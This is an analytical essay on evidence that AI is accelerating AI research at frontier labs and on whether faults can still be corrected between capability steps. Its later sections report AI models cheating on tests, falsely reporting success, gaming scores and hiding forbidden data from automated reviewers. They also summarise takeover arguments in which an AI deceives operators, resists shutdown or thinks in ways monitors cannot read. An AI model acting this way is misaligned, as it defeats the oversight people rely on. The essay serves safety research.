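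People also tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, according to an earlier METR study cited by the forum commenter wunan. Poor survey design can add to the error. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall level of risk, partly because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no".

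Surveys are most useful for tracking trends by asking the same people the same question repeatedly. Anthropic's fourfold and twelvefold figures come from different polls, so the rise between them may mean little.

### Lines of code

In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024. The figure had barely changed for four years before it rose. By May, Claude was writing more than 80% of the code that the company merged. These figures come from records rather than people's impressions, and Anthropic does not reward staff for the amount of code they produce. Even so, the company calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

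Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that made one class of errors a thousand times rarer. The engineer in charge estimated that the same work would have taken a person four years. The fixes were useful, but Anthropic probably would not have assigned an engineer to them for four years, so counting them as four years of saved labour exaggerates the gain. Code that works may also fall short in other ways. METR's *Notes* include a March 2026 finding that maintainers of open-source projects would have rejected about half of recent AI agents' changes that had passed a benchmark's automated tests.

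Kwa (2026) estimated what the eightfold figure implies for research as a whole. He argues that if each line of code is as good and as concise as before 2025, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than double a researcher's effective output. Suppose, for example, that coding makes up a third of research effort, and output depends on coding and other work in those proportions. Eight times as much code then doubles output, since 8^(1/3) = 2. If half of the new code is padding, output rises by a factor of only 4^(1/3), or about 1.6. Others at METR disagree with Kwa's assumptions and conclusion, and the assumption that code quality has held up is the hardest to check from outside.

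### Fixed research tasks

A laboratory can give each new model the same task and compare results. In Anthropic's exercise in speeding up the training code of a small model, Claude Opus 4 made the code about 3 times faster in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. The results are comparable because the goal and the checks stay the same, but a fixed goal also means that the exercise leaves out the work of deciding what to try to achieve. A score 17 times higher also does not mean that the laboratory progresses 17 times faster, because no one can convert the score into a pace of research.

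Anthropic's open-ended safety project, which tested whether a weaker model could reliably supervise a stronger one, came closer to real research. A score of 0% matches the weak supervisor's own performance, and 100% matches that of the strong model trained on correct answers. Two human researchers reached 23% in about a week. Claude-based agents reached 97% after a combined 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power. However, the result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Agents that can try hundreds of ideas against one scoring rubric may find a method that works better on the test than on the underlying problem.

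Anthropic has also tried to measure research judgement. It found 129 moments in real sessions when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed various models only the work up to that point, and asked what they would do next. A separate Claude, which could see how the session ended, judged whether the model or the researcher had the better idea. It preferred Claude Opus 4.5's idea 51% of the time in November 2025 and Mythos Preview's 64% of the time in April 2026. Because Anthropic picked moments when the researchers had chosen badly, these rates do not show that Claude has better judgement than they do. The improvement between models is more informative, although with 129 cases it is only about twice the sampling error.

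The most serious problem is that models quickly approach the maximum score on the tests. On CORE-Bench, which asks a model to reproduce published results from the original code and data, scores rose from about 20% to near the maximum in fifteen months. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, says that Anthropic's best task-based tests of research ability had saturated by August. Such tests can still show that a model has passed a certain level, but they no longer show by how much.

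### Capability indices and METR's assessment

A capability index combines many benchmarks on one scale, so it can still measure progress after models reach top scores on the easier tests. Epoch AI dates a 90% acceleration in its index to April 2024. In *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), Epoch AI fitted several kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted data it had not been fitted to. Three of the four measures had accelerated, which Epoch attributes to reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering. Since a new training method can speed up progress this much, acceleration is weak evidence of self-improvement unless something else points to AI as the cause.

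METR looked for that further evidence at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29, 2026. Its staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use. It did not request or receive access to try Anthropic's unreleased models. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that donations fund METR and that it accepts no payment for such work, although companies give it access and free use of their models.

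Most of the METR team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the figures for the part of this judgement that rests on public evidence. On Anthropic's version of Epoch's index, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

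The confidence interval covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. Other reasonable analyses, such as those that make different assumptions about how task difficulty is distributed, give anything from 1.1 to 2.9 times, and Brinsa reports that most of them fit the data about equally well. Including models from all developers gives 1.4 times. METR suggests that this figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. At 1.1 times there would be almost no acceleration to explain, so the index alone cannot support the conclusion.

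METR also relied on other evidence, but Anthropic, which had the right to redact non-public information, withheld from public view a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress, key intermediate measures, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. Anthropic also cancelled a planned check of how it divided computing power between capabilities and safety before METR had reached any conclusion. METR disclosed that one member of its team had declined a job offer from Anthropic, and that a colleague without that conflict had reviewed the member's work.

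METR's conclusion is the best outside evidence available, but readers have to take much of it on trust. It also describes a rate, whereas the danger of any one step depends on the time between successive models. In *dprkay's Shortform*, the forum user dprkay (2026) reads the recent trend on Anthropic's index as about 29 points a year. If a new model replaces the old one every three months, each step is about 7 points, compared with about 4 at the earlier rate.

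### The jump to Mythos Preview

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* takes its title from how far Mythos Preview scored above its predecessors. The article suggests that Anthropic may just have used more computing power. According to leaked information, the model belonged to a new tier, larger than the company's Opus models. If extra compute explains the jump, the pace might fall back once compute returned to its usual trend, but the article reports finding no reliable estimates of how much compute recent models had used. Anthropic's own benchmarks may also have made the jump look larger than outside tests would.

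A single jump at Mythos is unlikely to explain all later results. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone fit one jump at Mythos and no other change in pace. The unreleased models that METR plotted do not fit that pattern, and adding recent internal models raised the estimated acceleration from about 1.7 to 1.9. dprkay finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the data well.

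METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the overall acceleration, but a larger model could still have caused part of the jump in spring. The distinction matters for control because a company that trains a larger model chooses when the jump comes and can try to predict its size, whereas nobody at the company chose the steeper slope that followed.

### Pretraining loss

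Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before the later stages of training, so lower is better. It has remained useful while many benchmarks have become obsolete. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposed it as a common measure for AI developers and published OpenAI's own record.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the losses of 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out sample of OpenAI's code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

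This does not mean that OpenAI's models improved seven times as fast. Loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage that teaches a model to solve problems and write working code. Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, pointed this out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he published his own company's curve. Lorica (2026) notes in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* that OpenAI's GPT-4o and its reasoning model o3 had about the same pretraining loss, but their capability scores were 127 and 149.

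The opposite seems to have happened in 2026, when the loss broke from its trend but capability indices did not. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), a Swedish news report, describes METR's tentative explanation that models differ in how well they use a longer output. If earlier models gained mainly by learning to reason at greater length, and recent ones gain mainly from better pretraining, an index could rise steadily while the loss suddenly fell faster. METR calls this a hypothesis and says it has had less review than its usual research.

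Compute may explain part of the faster fall. The forum user gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, along with computing power it had been unable to use. This account fits a public statement by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, who described a model from about March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition. But a commenter quoted by Mowshowitz (2026) in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* thinks that much of the acceleration in AI research comes from using compute more efficiently, rather than from having more of it.

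OpenAI could largely settle the matter by publishing the training compute of each of the 13 models. If the new models lie on the old curve of loss against compute, scale explains the fall, but if they lie well below it, methods or data have improved. Until then, gw's account is at least as well supported as the idea that AI caused the break. That account is hardly reassuring, though, because one model that combined two years of accumulated ideas would be a large step even if people had thought of all of them.

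### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR's team guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration at Anthropic. They think other factors probably played a large role in late 2025. Anthropic's staff disagree about AI's share, and one person told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor.

*nostalgebraist's Shortform* suggests instead that Anthropic may have begun training reasoning models on a large scale later than OpenAI did. OpenAI's models began improving about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, and nobody credited that change to coding agents. Anthropic's public models show no such change in 2024, but a similar one in late 2025. This explanation fits the public scores at least as well as METR's. A new method adopted once should produce a steeper line that stays straight, while AI that keeps getting better at research should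 make the line curve upwards. One year of data since the break is too little to tell which is happening.

Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, accepts that AI made researchers more productive but argues that they also received more computing power for experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, which is a separate budget from research compute. Tadepalli uses a model in which software progress is proportional to labour^0.55 × compute^0.45. If AI multiplies labour by some factor, a company that wants the most from its money will multiply research compute by about the same factor, because additional ideas are worth little without the compute to test them. AI's contribution to labour then accounts for 55% of the acceleration and the added compute for 45%. Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026) applies this split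 to METR's 80%, attributing 44% to AI and 36% to compute.

The weak assumption is that extra compute always costs the same. A company has to buy more chips or take them from training and customers, and both options become more expensive as it adds more compute. If the cost of extra compute rises about two and a half times with each doubling, AI's share returns to 80%. The share also depends on what counts as a cause. If Anthropic had added the compute only because AI had made experiments easy to set up, the acceleration would not have happened without AI. But a company can't keep moving chips into research forever, so progress that depended on those moves should slow when they stop.

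Whether research compute also grew faster affects how strong the feedback loop looks. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, argues that a doubling of the pace of progress from more labour, without faster growth in compute, rules out the view that experiments already limit progress severely. This makes him much more confident that AI will soon automate AI research, but only moderately more confident that an intelligence explosion would follow, because a shortage of compute could still limit progress later. If Tadepalli is right, research compute did grow faster, and the doubling is much weaker evidence of what labour can do alone. Monthly figures for Anthropic's spending on experiments would settle the disagreement.

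### From a doubled pace to a tenfold labour speed-up

Cotra (2026) argues in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up researchers roughly tenfold. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in its assessment and did not see the unredacted version.

The calculation begins with effective compute. Because this is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, the growth rates of the two add up. If AI doubles the total while training compute keeps to its old trend, efficiency has to make up the whole difference, and its growth rate must rise by a factor of

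2 + (growth rate of training compute ÷ old growth rate of efficiency)

Cotra estimates this factor at about 2.5 to 3, which is right if training compute used to contribute at least half as much as efficiency and at most the same amount. Cotra then widens the range to between 2 and 3 because the size of the acceleration and AI's share of it are uncertain.

Efficiency in turn comes from labour and experiments. If the two matter equally and compute for experiments keeps to its old trend, progress grows only with the square root of labour, so making efficiency grow 2 to 3 times as fast takes 4 to 9 times the labour. Faster progress also uses up the easy ideas sooner, so the labour needed to keep up the new pace increases every month. Cotra therefore estimates that researchers would have to think, read, talk and do everything else about ten times faster, which is far more demanding than giving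 each of them ten assistants.

The result depends heavily on the inputs. The table leaves out the allowance for ideas getting harder to find and assumes that training compute and efficiency contributed equally in the past.

| Overall pace | Pace of efficiency gains | Labour needed, equal weights | Labour needed, compute has two-thirds of the weight | Labour needed if experiment compute rises in step |
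|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times | 4 times | 1.6 times |
| 1.4 times | 1.8 times | 3.2 times | 6 times | 1.8 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times | 27 times | 3 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times | 125 times | 5 times |

The lowest and highest paces mark the range that would not have surprised METR, which estimates a pace of 1.4 across all developers. The two-thirds weight on compute comes from Ho and Whitfill's study of OpenAI's spending. The last column shows Tadepalli's case. If he is right about experiments, doubling the pace requires only a threefold speed-up in labour, less than Anthropic's staff reported in March.

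The allowance for harder ideas is also rough, and may be too small. In the growth model used for forecasting, with β at 1 and efficiency tripling every year before the acceleration, three months of efficiency gains at double the old pace raise the labour needed from 4 times to about 7 times. Three months at triple the old pace raise it from 9 times to 27 times, more than twice what even the October polls suggest. This is a reason to doubt that AI labour alone doubled the pace. Either the acceleration was smaller, or hiring, experiment compute or a new method contributed to it.

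Cotra notes that ten is close to the twelvefold speed-up in the Slack polls, but this is weak support because both figures could easily be wrong by a factor of three. The argument does show that, unless other inputs grew faster too, the speed-up in labour must be considerably larger than the speed-up in progress. A laboratory that reports a small change in pace may therefore already depend heavily on AI.

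### Whether Anthropic has crossed its own threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". As Cotra describes it, the company reaches this threshold if it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to the research, and AI automation is a plausible cause.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) repeated this. Anthropic was less certain in the private version, which METR read. Brinsa reports that the central estimate there was just below 2 and that Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, but Anthropic also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2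 overall". METR calculated from figures in the private version that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

Both versions can be accurate, but the public wording suggests that the threshold is still some way off, while the private wording says the company cannot tell whether it has crossed it. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe was low, so the dispute was about how close the threshold was. METR's objections to the February report had been more basic. METR would probably have rejected the conclusion that the risk was very low based on that report's evidence alone, and it agreed only because of other evidence, including its own tests.

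By early November, Anthropic had told prospective investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. Cotra thinks the company has already met it. The second condition is easy to meet because AI need only be a plausible cause. The first is harder because it compares today's pace with the fastest earlier rate, and Anthropic's progress before late 2025 may have been unusually slow. A faster baseline would bring the ratio below METR's central estimate of about 2. But the company only has to expect a doubling, and *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year. Cotra's reading is reasonable, but the public evidence can't confirm it.

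### Agents that still struggle with research

METR and Anthropic both find that AI still depends on people for the most important parts of research. In the conference-paper experiment that Salvaggio cites, the models kept pursuing approaches that had failed. These failures appear to contradict a doubling.

An AI system can speed up research a great deal without being a good researcher. One person at Anthropic told METR that colleagues used to leave some ideas untested because each would have taken a day or two to code. With AI, they test far more. People still choose the ideas and judge the results. The gain comes from faster implementation, which is what current agents do best. METR criticised Anthropic's February report because its argument covered full automation but not the substantial acceleration that could come earlier.

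The failures are better evidence about how far the acceleration can go. If AI cannot speed up people's judgement, that judgement limits the overall speedup, as Amdahl's law describes, and a model that acquired it could suddenly increase the pace of research. Anthropic's test of next steps is therefore worth repeating with a larger and less selective sample.

People tend to overestimate their own gains, which makes surveys less reliable and weakens the apparent agreement between Cotra's tenfold figure and the polls. This bias doesn't affect benchmark scores or loss. Their more serious limitation is that they mostly cover tasks with clear answers. If models are improving fastest on the tasks that machines can grade, the index could rise twice as fast while open-ended research ability rises much less.

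### What an evaluator should demand to see

An evaluator needs a dated record of every substantial internal model, including those the company never released and those that disappointed. The record should give each model's training compute, pretraining loss and index score, and the day most staff could first use it. The evaluator could then check whether Mythos Preview or OpenAI's recent models were above the compute trend, and measure the size of each step as well as the average pace. Public release dates are a poor substitute for internal ones, because staff may have used a model to help build its successor for months before customers could use it.

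The company should also show how it divides its computing power among training, experiments, safety work and customers. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes regular reporting on compute allocation, AI's share of research and how well people oversee the company's AI agents, with outside evaluators embedded in the company to verify the figures. Anthropic cancelled the check on compute allocation during METR's visit, so an evaluator should get a written guarantee of that check before starting. The figures should separate experiments from final training runs, or they will not resolve the disagreement between Tadepalli and Davidson.

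To find out what AI itself contributes, a company could withhold its newest model from randomly chosen projects for a few weeks, then have people who do not know which projects had the model grade the results. The company would lose some progress, and the trial would miss benefits that spread across the whole company. The results would still be much better evidence than asking staff how productive they feel.

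Evaluators should also be able to test the unreleased models. If a company redacts the findings for commercial reasons, an outside party, such as a government body or a second evaluator, should read the full version. Mowshowitz supports a proposal for the US Congress to subpoena Anthropic's evidence.

The most valuable document for controlling the size of gains would be a forecast that the company files before each training run, giving a predicted loss and index score with a range for each. After each run, the evaluator would compare the forecast with the result. If successive models keep falling outside the predicted range, the company does not control the size of its capability gains, whatever its average pace. Kaplan notes that researchers already use loss to forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and METR saw Anthropic's forecasts for a future model but could not publish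 them.

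## Judging whether mistakes can still be corrected between steps

A laboratory that misjudges its next capability gain may lose only time if it can find and fix the successor's faults before the next step. The central safety question for any self-improvement process is whether the laboratory can do this. Iterative correction works when the laboratory can detect the fault, recover from the damage, and carry the fix over to the next system, and has enough time to make the fix.

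Developers meet all four conditions for many faults in current models. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, gives two examples. On impossible coding tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success in 29% of samples. These rates are high, but the faults appeared in tests, where they did no harm, and developers can give the next model the same tasks.

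### How a large gain can break each condition

A fault can stay hidden because the system lacks the ability to act on it. A model cannot behave well only in tests until it can tell them from real use. Before then, it behaves the same way in both, so testers see its other faults. Its successor may recognise tests and behave well only in them, and its better score will look like progress. A fault can also stay hidden because the model has no opportunity to act on it. For example, testers cannot learn whether a model would copy itself to outside computers while it has no realistic way of doing so.

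Conitzer distinguishes three levels of outcome, and whether people can recover from the damage depends on which one occurs. At the first level, a stronger version of today's AI that stays in the digital world might wipe data or shut down a power grid. People could probably rebuild, at great cost.

At the second level, where the AI runs factories and robots, switching off one data centre might not stop it, but people could still follow its reasoning and work out what went wrong. At the third level, people could not follow its reasoning or recognise a mistake, so they could not begin to correct one. Conitzer compares asking people for feedback on such a system's decisions to asking a dog whether to move to Japan or Turkey. The dog can show whether it wants dinner or the park first, but even after the move it barely understands what happened.

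Conitzer is not sure how anyone would argue that a process that really takes off will stop at the second level.

A fix may fail to carry over to a successor model because it blocks only one route to the bad behaviour. Suppose developers penalise a model for deleting tests it has failed, and it stops deleting them. If its successor can rewrite the program that runs the tests, it can avoid the penalty in a way the earlier model could not.

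Engineers can run out of time to repair a fault if the system causes harm or starts building its own successor first. A large capability gain can also produce several faults at once, which take much longer to diagnose if they interact. If an engineer knows that one of ten on/off settings is causing a fault, finding it takes at most ten tests. If the fault appears only under some combination of those settings, there are 1,024 combinations to consider.

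### The first critical try

*AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons for pessimism by Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), argues that mistakes must at some point become impossible to correct. He argues that at some level of capability, a system with the wrong goals could kill everyone. People can learn from failures below that level, but nobody would be left to learn from one above it. Someone will be the first to run a system above that level, and whatever keeps it safe has to work on that first try. One of his examples of such a system is an AI that could reach the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacks.

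Yudkowsky sets a low standard for success, since he would accept a powerful system with a less than 50% chance of killing more than a billion people. He expects that people with a hundred years and unlimited retries would solve the alignment problem. He is pessimistic about solving it in one try and before a deadline, which he thinks exists because five other developers will reach the same capability within about two years of the first.

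If some failures are unrecoverable, then almost by definition somebody will face a first critical try. The dispute is over how much practice on weaker systems helps. Yudkowsky grants that people can gather "all sorts of information" from them, but he expects many of the worst problems to appear only later. One such problem is a system that changes its outward behaviour to look safer than it is. He guesses that this problem comes about midway in the order in which problems appear, so about half would first appear after behaviour has stopped being reliable evidence. He presents this as a guess made in ignorance, without data to support it.

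He also expects a fast gain to break many safeguards at about the same time, and he compares this to human evolution. Natural selection shaped people to leave descendants, and for most of prehistory their desires served that end well enough. Then technology advanced very quickly, bringing contraception and many other changes, and many of the conditions that had linked people's desires to reproduction stopped holding at about the same time.

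Small steps reduce this problem but cannot remove it. If steps are small, the first system above the critical level closely resembles the last one below it, which people have already tested. After a large step, the two systems may have little in common. But even a tiny step across the level is a critical try, and people will probably not know exactly where the level is.

### Whether good behaviour carries over as well as ability

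The argument about the critical try is much stronger if training teaches abilities that work everywhere but good behaviour that holds only in familiar situations. Nate Soares, also of MIRI, makes that claim in *A central AI alignment problem* (2022). He expects that at some point a system will become good at fields far outside its training, such as physics and bioengineering, but that its alignment, meaning its pursuit of the goals its developers intend, will not extend to those fields. He calls this the "sharp left turn".

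Soares imagines a company called OpenMind that trains an AI in many games and simulations. The AI follows instructions in English, lets designated characters remove it from a game, and answers moral questions correctly. OpenMind concludes that alignment was easy. Then the AI's abilities grow far beyond its training. It has still learned not to fool itself about the world, but its training to accept shutdown stops working. It starts to deceive its operators where that is useful.

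The claimed asymmetry between reasoning and goals comes from the feedback each gets in training. Many different tasks teach the same lessons about how to reason accurately, and a system with false beliefs makes bad predictions, which training corrects. Training doesn't correct goals in a comparable way, because a goal that merely coincides with what developers want in every training situation earns the same reward as the goal they intended. The two goals lead to different behavior only when the system has new options.

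Like Yudkowsky, Soares does not think such a leap requires self-improvement. For someone running a self-improvement process, the claim means that a fix can pass every test on the current model and still fail in the successor. The claim is also hard to test in advance. Soares does not count good answers to moral questions as evidence against it, and he admits that people who doubt him now will probably keep doubting him until it is too late. He says a technical understanding of intelligence could change his mind, as could seeing systems pass certain capability thresholds without a turn.

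In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares describe another way a safeguard could fail unnoticed. In their takeover story, an AI's thoughts end up in a kind of different language, whose content differs from ours as science differs from folk theory. Conitzer notes that such thinking would get past any guardrail that works by detecting bad thoughts. The story is not evidence that this will happen, but it describes a risk for laboratories that rely on reading a model's written reasoning.

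Several writers reject the lesson from evolution. According to Steven Byrnes's review, *“Sharp Left Turn” discourse* (2025), Quintin Pope argues that humans pulled ahead because they could pass on far more ideas than any other animal. In his view, language models have already made that jump because they absorb human ideas on the same scale. Byrnes thinks this account is incomplete. He argues that progress also requires people to select the ideas that hold up and build on them without limit, which takes people far beyond what anyone taught them and gives them choices that never arose before, such as birth control and ice cream.

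Byrnes wrote that publicly available models could not yet select and accumulate ideas in this way to any significant degree. AI research agents in 2026 do this in a narrow form, by testing their own ideas, keeping what scores well and extending one another's code, so Pope's reassurance is weaker than it was in 2023.

Optimists claim that alignment generalises further than capabilities. In Byrnes's summary, an AI with a robust motive to be obedient can apply it in many situations, including new ones. Pessimists doubt that training has produced such a motive. Both could be right, because a real wish to obey would probably survive a large capability gain, while a habit that only resembles one might not. Tests on the current model may not distinguish the two. Like the optimists, Byrnes does not think evolution is a good analogy for AI training, but he is still mostly pessimistic. He traces part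 of the disagreement to how much autonomy and supervision each side imagines the AI having.

### What weaker systems can teach

In *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) accepts that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but argues that they can learn how from earlier experiments and failures. They can build small models that show a known failure, try to meet standards for understanding a model's inner workings, and see which fixes last. He also sees no need for safety training to survive one drastic jump in intelligence, because developers can keep training models as their intelligence gradually rises.

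Christiano also does not expect models to hide a dangerous ability until it is complete, because training rewards impressive results and selects against systems that hold back. He considers animal breeding, where the breeder deliberately selects for temperament, a better analogy than evolution. He thinks that if smart, friendly people carefully bred humans for friendliness, the method would plausibly keep working until well beyond current human ability.

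He also answers Yudkowsky's point about deception. He argues that people can study deceptive behaviour in advance. If they fail to solve it, they are doomed whatever other problems exist, and if they succeed, they can study those other problems with systems that no longer deceive them. This is a good answer if the problems appear in order, with time between them. A large gain removes that time, because deception and the problems it conceals can appear in the same successor.

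Current models support Christiano's view that faults show early. They cheat on tests and misreport their work while still too weak to do irreparable harm, and developers have learned from these faults. This does not prove that the resulting fixes will hold in a much stronger system. Christiano also sees a weakness in relying on experience. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so commercial failure will not force them to solve it in time. His reply is strongest for a developer that takes small steps and investigates each fault before going on, but competition discourages developers from working this way.

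### Whether AI can speed up the repairs

Christiano also argued that by the time AI could double the pace of AI research, it could greatly speed up alignment research too. If so, developers could still do as much work on correcting mistakes between steps, even if faster self-improvement left them fewer months to do it. METR estimates that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, so developers can begin to check this prediction.

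The best-known test is Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment, the open-ended safety project in which agents closed 97% of a performance gap and two human researchers closed 23%. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues had a small language model with half a billion parameters (its adjustable numbers) judge which of two chat replies was better. The task was to use these unreliable judgements to train a model eight times as large. The small model stands in for people who must supervise an AI more capable than they are. The two researchers tuned four known methods. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked in parallel for five days, sharing findings and code.

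The agents' methods did less well outside the original test. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best one closed 94% of the gap on mathematics and 47% on programming. The second best closed 75% on mathematics and made programming results worse. Wen and colleagues also used Anthropic's production training system to try one method on Claude Sonnet 4. It had closed 78% of the gap in the original test, but it improved Sonnet 4 by only half a point, too little to distinguish from noise. The researchers suspect that they applied it too crudely. Even so, a fix that worked on a small model did not work on a large one, and corrections could fail in the same way after a large step in capability.

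The agents also cheated in ways no researcher had predicted. On mathematics tasks, one agent noticed that the most common answer was usually right and ignored the weak teacher. On programming tasks, agents ran the code to see whether it worked. Others worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. Anthropic detected and disqualified these entries, but when the researchers patched the environment, the agents found new ways to cheat.

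*Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), a follow-up, gives better evidence that fixes can carry over. The researchers asked agents to reduce ten known faults, including deception, flattery of the user's opinions and compliance with disguised harmful requests. In each attempt, an agent could train a small model for about half an hour. It saw its scores on three to five benchmarks but did not know about another that the researchers held back. For all ten faults, the model trained with the best method scored better than the untrained model on the hidden benchmark, and the methods still worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large. Agents that had only one benchmark to improve did not find methods that generalised.

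Chen, Wen and Kirchner also asked 28 experienced researchers for ideas, giving each up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven faults for which people had proposed one, overtaking it after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the people could not revise their ideas after seeing results and the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts. In an early trial at larger scale, agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 using about 2,400 examples, and it came close to the released model's scores on the same ten faults.

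This substantially supports the claim that AI speeds up correction, since an agent costs about $4 an hour and can work around the clock. But it covers only two of the four conditions, making a fix quickly and carrying it over to a moderately larger model. People had already found and measured all ten faults, so the experiments do not show that agents can find a fault nobody has thought to test for. They also do not show that agents can undo the damage a fault has caused.

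Chen, Wen and Kirchner detected cheating in 2.4% of the 1,601 runs they monitored, a figure that excludes any cheating the monitors missed. Some agents resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance, and others hid their use of forbidden data from the automated reviewer.

### Handing the whole job to AI

Some researchers want AI systems to take over alignment research entirely once people can no longer keep up. Conitzer calls fully automated alignment research "a contradiction in terms". People would have to build the AI that takes over, and making it trustworthy is itself alignment work, the last that people would do. If they get it wrong, they have no later chance to correct it. Conitzer allows one possible exception, an AI that simulates people so faithfully that using it would count as consulting them, but nobody can build that now. He thinks some automated alignment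 is better than none, but that relying on it in a runaway process would be a "Hail Mary".

His objection applies to a process in which each system approves the next, not to the 2026 experiments, in which people chose the problems, wrote the scoring rules and inspected the results. Bowkis and colleagues describe a plan in which systems do help approve their successors. People first establish that an initial agent is not scheming, meaning secretly pursuing a goal of its own. That agent then helps gather the evidence that its successor is safe, and each later agent does the same for the next. The plan relies on the capability gap being small at every stage, so that each agent is able to align its successor.

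Bowkis and colleagues argue that the plan could fail even if every agent is honest. If the agents find no way to align a successor, people know and can stop. It is worse if convincing research contains an error that nobody notices. In most sciences, later work exposes such errors. Physicists believed for decades that light travelled through an invisible medium, the aether, until experiments and then relativity led them to abandon the idea. That mistake hurt nobody, but an over-optimistic safety assessment could lead a company to deploy a dangerous system before anyone finds the error.

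Training makes these errors harder to see. If developers reward agents for research that people approve of, the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents also produce so much research that reviewers feel pressure to hurry.

Christiano replies that checking work is much easier than producing it in nearly every field. The weak-to-strong experiment partly supports him, since Wen and colleagues spent far less time understanding the agents' solutions than they would have spent inventing them. But the methods they checked had scores. There is no such score for judging whether a set of experiments shows that a successor is safe, and people may get that judgement systematically wrong. AI will therefore probably speed up the repair of measurable faults before it speeds up judging whether enough repairs have been made.

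### When smooth growth is enough to defeat correction

Correction can also fail without a sudden jump in capability. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, compare the capability of AI systems with the combined capacity of developers, governments and technical safeguards to understand, monitor and interrupt them. The gap widens whenever capability grows faster than this capacity for control. They add that a widening gap is not necessarily unsafe, because existing safeguards may be stronger than currently needed. They also note that neither quantity has an agreed measure.

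Overseers can lose the ability to check a system reliably even if every step is the same size. Suppose, on an invented scale, that they can reliably check systems up to 20 points more capable than today's. Each step adds 3 points of capability, while better tools raise the overseers' limit by 2, so the margin shrinks by 1 point per step and is gone after 20 steps. The laboratory then has a record of 20 safe steps, which makes the next one look safer than it is.

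The same arithmetic limits what faster alignment research can achieve. If AI doubles the speed of both alignment and capability research, the margin still disappears after 20 steps, but in half the time. To avoid this, AI has to help oversight more than it helps capability. At present it seems more likely to help capability more, because developers can measure capability directly, while alignment researchers mostly have to rely on indirect signs.

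Faults can also build up gradually. Anthropic describes a possible future in which the rare misalignment in today's models compounds as those models build their successors, becoming more frequent and less well understood until people lose control. This kind of gradual, unintended change in goals or safe behaviour over successive steps is called drift. A test that compares each system only with its predecessor could miss drift, because each difference may be too small to notice.

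### A worked example

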